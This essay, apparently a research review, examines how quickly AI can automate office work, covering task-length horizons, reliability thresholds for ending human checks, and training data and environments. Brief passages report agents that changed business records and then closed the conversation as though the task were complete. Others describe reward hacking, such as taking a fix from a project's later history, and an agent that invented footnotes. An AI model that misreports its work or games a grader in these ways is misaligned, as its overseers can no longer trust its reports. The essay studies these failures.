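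In a recent test of judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The number of useful designs showed no progress, but a graded scale showed plenty. Faisal reports that METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A modeller who saw only the number of useful designs would be surprised if the next model produced several.

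How capable AI appears also depends on how good an answer must be to pass. In the March version of the survey, the best models of mid-2024 had a 50 percent horizon of about three hours when answers only had to be minimally sufficient, but nine minutes when they had to match an average worker's.

The scale used for task length can also create an apparent surge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI would have become able to do 2-minute and 30-minute tasks at about the same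 time.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem has no general solution because no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so nobody can say whether an improvement was large or small. The objection applies to claims about capability in the abstract, but not to the share of reports that an agency can use without edits, which has a definite meaning. Modellers of automation need to know how quickly that share rises.

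### What happens to an individual task

Both curves show averages over groups of tasks, which can hide sudden improvement on individual tasks. If AI succeeds at 60 percent of hour-long tasks, it might always succeed at the same 60 percent and always fail at the rest, or it might succeed at each task 60 percent of the time. In the first case, the survey's flat curve would only mean that the tasks' thresholds have little to do with their length.

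The survey can't distinguish these cases because each model answered an example only once, and usually one person rated the answer. METR, by contrast, runs an agent on each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed all six attempts or failed all six, as the threshold assumption requires. But on a third of them it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which the assumption rules out, and the true share is probably higher. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will pass all six attempts slightly more than half the time, so GPT-5 must sometimes fail some of the tasks it passed every time in the test. Whether a success rate of nine in ten is enough for an employer to stop checking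 the work depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### ARC-AGI-3 and other rapid gains

The best recent evidence for a sudden crossing comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The rise on the standard setup took eight months, whereas a rise from 1 to 70 percent would have taken about 15 years at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured.

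Scores rose more slowly on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent a year and a half later.

These tests measure reasoning and don't consist of tasks that people are paid to do. Their designers also looked for problems that people find easy and AI found hard, so scores started near zero. A sample of ordinary work would include many tasks that AI could already do and would show a smaller change. Still, ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can go from failing nearly all of a varied group of problems to solving most of them within a year, which a forecaster relying only on the survey would have thought extremely unlikely.

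### Whether compute explains the jumps

A sudden rise supports the threshold assumption only if growing compute caused it. At the growth rates that Korinek and Suh and the *GATE* paper cite, effective compute grows about fourfold in eight months. For compute to explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, most of the environments would need thresholds within a factor of four of each other. That is conceivable for problems of the same kind, but in the models described earlier, thresholds span about six orders of magnitude.

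Training compute can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 percentage points when testers ran it in a different setup, without further training. Some of the gain may have come from additional runtime compute, which Davidson's model and *GATE* allow for. Some may also have come from tools or instructions that suited the model better, which neither takes into account.

Training methods changed over the same period. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem and learns from whether it succeeded, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. It works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can for ARC-AGI-3 and most of METR's tasks but not for a deposit dispute. A new method can therefore sharply improve results on some tasks and barely change them on others, even if the tasks had similar thresholds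 before.

Larger training runs haven't reliably produced jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's might raise METR's 50 percent horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Developers scaled up both, but the horizon was a little over two hours. It had been doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

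The survey contains a more direct sign that compute and methods have different effects. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. If both improvements came from a single quantity called effective compute, both should have varied with task length in the same way. The comparison is rough, because parameters are only one component of training compute and developers keep the size of many leading models secret. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine shorter ones, which a larger model doesn't automatically get.

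## Reliability: how often AI must succeed before people stop checking

People can start using AI for a task long before they can stop checking its work. The letting agency's clerk spends 20 minutes checking each report that AI drafts. The agency should stop only when a check costs more than the errors it prevents would.

Let p be the share of drafts with a serious error and C the cost of a check. L is the cost of an error that leaves the office, over and above the cost of correcting it there. If checks catch every error, skipping them pays when:

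p × L < C

If the clerk's time costs $30 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $10. An error might cost $1,000 if the report misses damage that the tenant should have paid for, so the agency should keep checking until fewer than 1 percent of drafts contain such an error. If an error costs only $50 in apologies and amendments, the agency can stop checking once fewer than 20 percent of drafts contain one. The AI therefore has to succeed 99 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second, even though it writes the same report.

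The limits also depend on what share of errors the checks catch. A clerk who catches only half prevents half of the losses, so the limits double to 2 and 40 percent.

The agency also has to know the error rate. An AI that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of producing 300 good reports in a row, so the agency has to check about 300 reports and find no errors before it can be confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Another firm's record may not help, because error rates can change with the setting, as they do when radiology models are used at a new hospital.

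Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) illustrates how much the harm from an error can vary. Its author asked an AI agent to copy a finished article into a newsletter platform. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. In a private draft, the same mistakes would have taken a few minutes to fix.

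In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents whose work a person approves from agents that act unattended. They argue that human review allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite their mistakes. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not work unattended.

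### How errors accumulate

If AI gets each step of a job right with probability s, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability sⁿ. With 99 percent success per step, it finishes only about 37 percent of 100-step jobs. To finish 99 percent of them, it has to get each step right about 99.99 percent of the time.

| Success on a 100-step job | Success needed on each step | Errors allowed per 10,000 steps |
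|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 99.31 percent | 69 |
| 80 percent | 99.78 percent | 22 |
| 90 percent | 99.89 percent | 11 |
| 99 percent | 99.99 percent | 1 |

An agent that repairs its own mistakes can be less reliable at each step. If it notices and fixes nine in ten, 99 percent success per step is enough to finish about 90 percent of 100-step jobs. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents on long decision-making tasks rarely recovered after a first error. Their average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last third. Larger models tended to be more accurate per step, but the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of model size was only 0.36.

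The same step can also be harder in a longer job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 87 percent of runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got all 24 right in only 72 percent.

In a follow-up, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Error rates fell to the level of a short task when Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. An office could divide long jobs this way, but someone would have to check the work at the halfway point. Zhao tested only two models and one kind of arithmetic, so we don't know how large the effect would be in office work.

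### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's time horizons. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If T is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

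success = 2^(−t ÷ T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon is about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. If this relationship held for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50 percent horizon is about a working week, its 99 percent horizon would be about 35 minutes.

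The model also implies a long wait between the first successes and reliable work. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. At METR's estimate of the recent doubling time, roughly 3.6 months, the wait would be a little under two years.

The model fitted early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes under the model, and METR measured 15 minutes. The model fitted GPT-5 less well. It implied an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes.

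In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at each point in a task if it hasn't failed already, is constant. A re-analysis of METR's data had let this rate vary, and it appeared to fall during the task for every model. Ord concluded that 99 percent horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 99 percent of the time, are probably even shorter than a constant rate implied. But two curves that fit the data about equally well gave 99 percent horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain".

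The measured hazard can also fall with task length when the hazard within each kind of task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Average success is 62 percent on 20-minute tasks and still 44 percent on 200-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 62 percent success at 20 minutes would mean less than 1 percent at 200. The average falls slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks.

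Zhao proves that success curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which Zhao cites, found that repeated runs all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent.

Zhao found no model whose hazard, the chance of failing at each point given success so far, clearly fell during a task. For most leading models, it seemed to rise. But in the newer release of METR's data, the rise was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was false in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

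Long tasks may also fail for reasons other than accumulated errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess opponent's rating, and explains the data about as well as accumulated errors do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that METR's curve and an exponential one ranked models similarly and gave roughly similar 50 percent horizons on mathematical programming problems. Measurements around 50 percent success are therefore little help in predicting when an employer can stop checking.

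### Repeating the same task

Researchers increasingly run an agent several times on each task and count the tasks on which it succeeds every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25 percent of tasks. If each attempt had had an independent 61 percent chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded all eight times on only 2 percent of tasks, so it must have been much more likely to succeed at some tasks than at others. On a later version of the test, *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 90 percent and succeeded on all three attempts for 82 percent of tasks.

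In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and had them try each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's records ended up exactly right.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
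| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 percent | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 percent | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 percent | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 percent | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks on every attempt. The threshold assumption describes Astra reasonably well, since it either always passed or always failed three quarters of the tasks, but it describes Kimi-K3 poorly, since that model's results varied from one attempt to the next on four fifths of them.

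An agent that fails once in 30 attempts would succeed 20 times in a row about half the time, so 20 straight successes don't show that an agent can work unchecked. Some of the variation may also come from the test, in which an AI model played the customers. In a separate sample, AI judges found that this model made an unsupported statement in about 10 percent of conversations.

Other tests also found unstable results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 of them had five. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 programming tasks selected for difficulty. On 80 of them, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

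Failures can be hard to see. In 81 percent of the failed runs that Li, Ko and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed the company's records and then ended the conversation as if the work were complete. A clerk who read only the closing message would approve most of these runs. Inspecting the records takes longer, and under the stopping rule, a longer check is worthwhile only at a higher error rate, so the agency may accept more errors because they are hard to find.

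### Whether reliability keeps up with average success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many were sensitive to rewording. Overall, reliability improved far less than average success, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a more open-ended test that involves web browsing and handling files.

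Part of this result comes from how they measured consistency. For a task with success rate q, their score for consistent outcomes is:

consistency = (2q − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, its score stays at 0.64, even though it makes a ninth as many errors. The score is useful for finding unpredictable agents, but an employer who wants to know when to stop checking needs the error rate.

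Other evidence is more favourable to newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that a model had solved in at least two separate runs. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved these tasks more consistently. But a run could include many answers, and on most benchmarks it counted as a success if any of them was right. The result therefore applies best to work where someone or something can pick out the right answer.

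Consistency on the business tasks has also improved rapidly but unevenly. Of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least once, it passed 25 percent on every attempt, compared with 60 percent for Opus 5. The share fell from 28 percent for GPT-5.4 to 19 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

### Human error, AI checkers and retries

People make mistakes too, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from AI. If an agency lets clerks send reports unchecked and 2 percent contain serious errors, it has no reason to demand a 1 percent error rate from AI when the errors are equally harmful. In METR's data, human experts succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half.

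The comparison with people works best for short tasks and isolated errors. Ord noted that people still succeeded at more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected if their chance of failing in each minute were constant, though mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern. An AI system that misunderstands a clause may also repeat the mistake at every agency that uses the system, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding affects one agency's reports.

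A second AI could do the checking. Suppose 5 percent of drafts contain errors and the second AI catches 90 percent of them, leaving errors in 0.5 percent of drafts. If each error costs $1,000, a human check would prevent an average loss of $5 per draft and cost $10, so the agency can drop it. But if half of the errors are ones that neither AI can detect, and the second AI catches 90 percent of the rest, 2.75 percent of drafts still contain errors. The human check then prevents an average loss of $27.50, which is more than the $10 it costs.

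AI's ability to judge its own work varies with the task. McFadyen and colleagues had models answer questions repeatedly, with or without telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, repeated answers raised success by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On a software benchmark where the models could run code, success rose by 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. This fits the idea that AI can check its work more easily when it has something to test it against.

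Sending the clerk only the doubtful drafts works if the AI's confidence separates good drafts from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had become worse.

Retries can make an inconsistent agent useful. Kimi-K3 passed 94 percent of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 71 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If a computer could identify the successful attempts at almost no cost, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice, even though it is less consistent.

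However, Li, Ko and colleagues restored the company's records before each attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that measures of this kind assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for code in a test environment or an unsent draft, but a payment to the wrong customer is still a problem after the agent tries again. The paper adds that the cost of each success must include failed attempts, recovery and review.

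### One task with many thresholds

A modeller could raise each task's threshold to the compute at which AI is reliable enough to work unchecked. This could work for tasks where errors and checks cost about the same wherever the task is done, as may be true of code that many firms run through the same automated tests. For most office work, these costs vary, so no single success rate would be right.

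Suppose three agencies pay $10 for each check and lose $50, $200 and $1,000 for each error. They should stop checking when error rates fall to 20, 5 and 1 percent, respectively. In their March survey results, Mertens and colleagues estimated that AI's failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, the second agency would stop checking about five or six years after the first, and the third 10 to 14 years after the first. Even if AI improved twice as fast, the same task would take five to seven years to pass from people to AI at all three agencies.

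An agency's threshold can also change while the AI stays the same. If the agency gives landlords and tenants a week to correct a report before anyone relies on it, errors do less harm and the agency can stop checking at a lower success rate. If a court makes the agency liable for missed damage, the agency needs a higher success rate before it stops. A compute threshold can account for reliability only if the modeller also specifies how much errors harm the user and how easily the user can find them.

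## What training studies show about data, feedback and physical access

A letting agency that wants AI to settle deposit disputes may have only a few dozen old disputes on file, and a larger training run won't add any. Davidson lists as a limitation that his simulation leaves out data and training environments, which are practice settings where AI attempts tasks and gets scores. He suggests that a fuller framework might have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data and environments.

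Including data in the forecast could lengthen or shorten the predicted time to automation, depending on how quickly developers can collect the data. Rising investment and help from AI would speed up data collection, much as they speed up chip design. But Davidson points out that the amount of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

### How much compute can make up for missing data

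The best-known estimate of the tradeoff comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The original estimates were 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

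Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can spend it on a larger model, more text or both. A larger model reduces only the part of the loss that depends on model size. If the text runs out, the part that depends on the amount of text remains, however large the model is. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that the benefit of further repetition eventually disappeared.

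DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Its successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text, using about the same compute. It did better on most tests. Under DeepMind's original formula for predicting loss from parameters and data, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla's predicted loss, however large. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Under their estimates, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla's predicted loss on Gopher's data, using about seven times Chinchilla's compute.

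Depending on which estimates are right, either seven times as much compute could have made up for Gopher's missing text, or no amount could have. To measure a FLOP-data gap, a modeller needs to know how much extra compute would make up for missing data in every kind of work, and language modelling is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to measure this.

Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest of its original Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. Developers also now do more training after a model has learned to predict text. The Chinese developer Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by training Kimi K3 further. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and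 reports gains in every one.

Compute still matters a great deal in this later stage. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning so that scores would keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, over many thousands of steps. But the model also needs suitable tasks to practise on. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that data and compute are complements, so spending far too little on one wastes most of the money spent on the other. Mechanize sells training tasks and has an interest in this conclusion, but the scaling law implies the same. Compute can replace some data when the shortage is small, but less and less as the shortage grows.

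The law also describes average loss over a huge mixture of text. A model can be trained on trillions of tokens, almost none of which are about how adjudicators weigh photographs of a stained carpet.

### Why coding and mathematics came first

Reinforcement learning needs a grader to score a model's many attempts at a task, so that training can make the successful approaches more likely. The grader can be a simple program when the task has a definite right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where this works. Mathematics problems don't need a simulated workplace, and software projects often come with tests that a computer can run.

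SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn its GPT-4o model into o1, the largest gains came in subjects with checkable answers. Erdil notes that programmers no longer have to write rules for a task, but that precise criteria for success still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because identical scores give no information about which approach was better. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, compared with about 73 percent for a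 model with a 2 percent chance per attempt.

This gives the threshold assumption some support. Extra compute might raise success on a task from 0.1 to only 2 percent, which no employer would notice, but still make the task trainable. Performance could then improve quickly. But crossing this threshold does nothing unless someone has built the task and its grader. If two tasks become trainable at the same level of compute and developers have built an environment for only one, AI may soon master that one and keep failing at the other.

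Good graders are also hard to write. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains AI to operate computers, requires each grader to score the starting state 0 and a correctly finished state 1. If the task is to send a rent reminder, the grader might check that the right tenant has received a letter with the right amount. A grader can meet both conditions and still pass a rude letter, so the system has a further stage that looks for such faults.

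Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. On a software task, for example, a model may find the official fix in the project's later history. Graders can also reject good work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the AI data industry, reports that OpenAI checked 138 problems from a popular coding test and found substantial faults in 59.4 percent of them. Coding is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so graders for reports and negotiations probably have more faults.

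### Whether the gains carry over to other work

If training on mathematics also made AI better at deposit disputes, the lack of a grader for disputes would matter less. Experiments on reasoning tasks find some transfer, but it is uneven. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra results by 29.1 percent and geometry results by 22.3 percent, although the model hadn't trained on either. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved scores on written exams.

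Results for closely related subjects conflict. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved coding and training on coding improved mathematics, while *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025) found that mathematics training often made coding worse. In the second study, models trained on code sometimes answered other questions in a format the grader couldn't read, so some of the harm had little to do with reasoning.

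Data may explain part of the pattern. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects helped models most in mathematics, code and science. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved mainly with direct training. The researchers point out that these last three subjects are rarer in the text models are first trained on. Training on other subjects seems to bring out knowledge a model already has, so it helps less where the original data were scarce.

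Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested subjective work more directly in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised mathematics, and a program checked their answers. Others practised open-ended conversation, and their answers were scored by a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | Competition mathematics, percent correct | Conversation, percent of comparisons won |
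|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice improved conversation considerably, perhaps partly because the original model had no training as an assistant. But conversation practice improved it about twice as much, and improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from a wider range of subjects, didn't close the gap in conversation, winning only 30.3 percent of the comparisons.

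The source of the feedback mattered. The two methods used the same starting model and number of prompts, so effective compute can't easily explain why they differ greatly on conversation but little on mathematics. However, the models were small, and another AI judged the conversations. Pleasing a reader is also easier to score than winning a dispute, whose result the agency learns weeks later.

Slow feedback creates another problem, which none of these experiments tests. Reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task, but an adjudicator decides a dispute once, based on one submission, so the agency can't submit 64 versions and see which ones win. It could pay experienced adjudicators to score them, or train a reward model on the adjudicators' past preferences. In either case, the AI would learn what adjudicators say they would accept, which may differ from what they accept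 when they also have the tenant's evidence.

### The price and supply of training environments

Developers pay for feedback that doesn't arise naturally. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Barber and Denain collected typical prices for environments and tasks:

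| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. The attempts then cost $480 in total, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs.

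Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure isn't limited to training.

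A rough calculation suggests that developers could afford to pay for practice examples covering most office work. Mertens and colleagues selected 11,768 tasks as suitable for AI. If each task needed 100 examples at $1,000 per example, the total cost would be about $1.2 billion. If each needed 10,000 examples, the total would be about $118 billion, and developers would have to choose which tasks to cover. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many examples a task needs.

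The supply of good environments may be a tighter limit than their price. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies building them and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites. But Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was increasing output without losing quality. They could find experts fairly easily, but had more trouble managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't getting AI to write the tasks. One interviewee complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

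*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a typical benchmark for AI agents has a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

Developers are now training models on office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour work that is valuable and easy to quantify. This affects the order in which tasks are automated, because a common task with a clear result may get thousands of practice examples while a rarer one gets none, even if the rarer task needs no more compute.

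### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face or balance on a bicycle without being able to explain how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this idea to argue that programmers could only automate work whose rules somebody could state, which was why computers had taken over bookkeeping but not cleaning or persuasion.

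Autor described two ways around the problem of tacit knowledge. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so a machine needs less judgement, as they do in factories, or they can let the machine learn from examples. Few English speakers can explain how they order adjectives, but language models learned the order from examples in their writing. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle when it leaves traces in the finished work.

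Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found signs of this among 5,179 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly changed. The economists think the tool learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others. Support chats suit this kind of learning because the transcript contains nearly everything the agent and the customer did.

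The letting agency's records are less complete. Its reports describe the damage a clerk found, but don't mention that the clerk moved a wardrobe because the room smelled damp. An AI trained on a million such reports could learn to write them well without learning where to look for damage.

Developers try to fill this gap by buying recordings of people at work. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a work record with the full sequence of actions. Such recordings can partly replace feedback. Barber and Denain explain that a developer can train a model to imitate one good example, which helps when examples are easy to produce but results are hard to grade.

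But imitation has limits. *Kimi K2.5* found that adding step-by-step visual examples designed by people made the model worse at generalising, and that training on text examples alone worked better at that stage of training. Recordings also show what a person did but not why, and the reason may depend on something the person saw and ignored.

Workers acquire much of their tacit knowledge on the job. An AI system can learn in a similar way if an agency gives it past files to read or pays for further training on them, but one agency has few examples. If 1,000 agencies each had 200 disputes a year and pooled their records, AI could learn from 200,000 disputes a year, far more than any clerk sees in a career. Whether they pool their records depends on privacy and competition between the agencies, and measures of compute don't include either factor.

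These tasks may also make up a larger share of the economy than they do of all tasks. Schaal found that occupations whose tasks scored higher on tacit knowledge tended to pay more. Davidson weights tasks by pay, so errors in these tasks' thresholds would affect his forecast more.

### What happened when Moonshot removed training data

Developers can measure the value of data by training one version of a model with them and another without. Such comparisons are rarely public, but Moonshot published one for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because anyone can download the model, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

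| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the material | 81 percent |
| Version trained with the material | 90.5 percent |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from both an intermediate stage of training and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. In the test, the model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The targets included the Linux operating system's core.

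Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Two versions of one model, built in nearly the same way, therefore performed differently on a particular kind of work because of their training data. A model of automation that assigns both versions the same effective compute would predict no difference.

Even without the specialised material, the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the skill seems to have come from better general coding and reasoning, as a forecaster who emphasises compute would expect.

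The experiment can't show how far this holds for other tasks. Hacking is close to ordinary programming, which has plenty of data and graders, but deposit disputes or boiler repair may not be close to any task with as much of either. Moonshot also didn't report how much extra compute would have restored the lost 9.5 points. That figure would have shown how much compute it takes to replace a given amount of data on one real task.

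### Robots and physical presence

Davidson's forecasts cover cognitive tasks, which he defines as any work that the brain does or that a person could in principle do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include interpreting what they see but not turning the wrench. Automating all cognitive tasks would therefore require AI that can interpret a scene like a flooded bathroom, and that AI would need data from such places.

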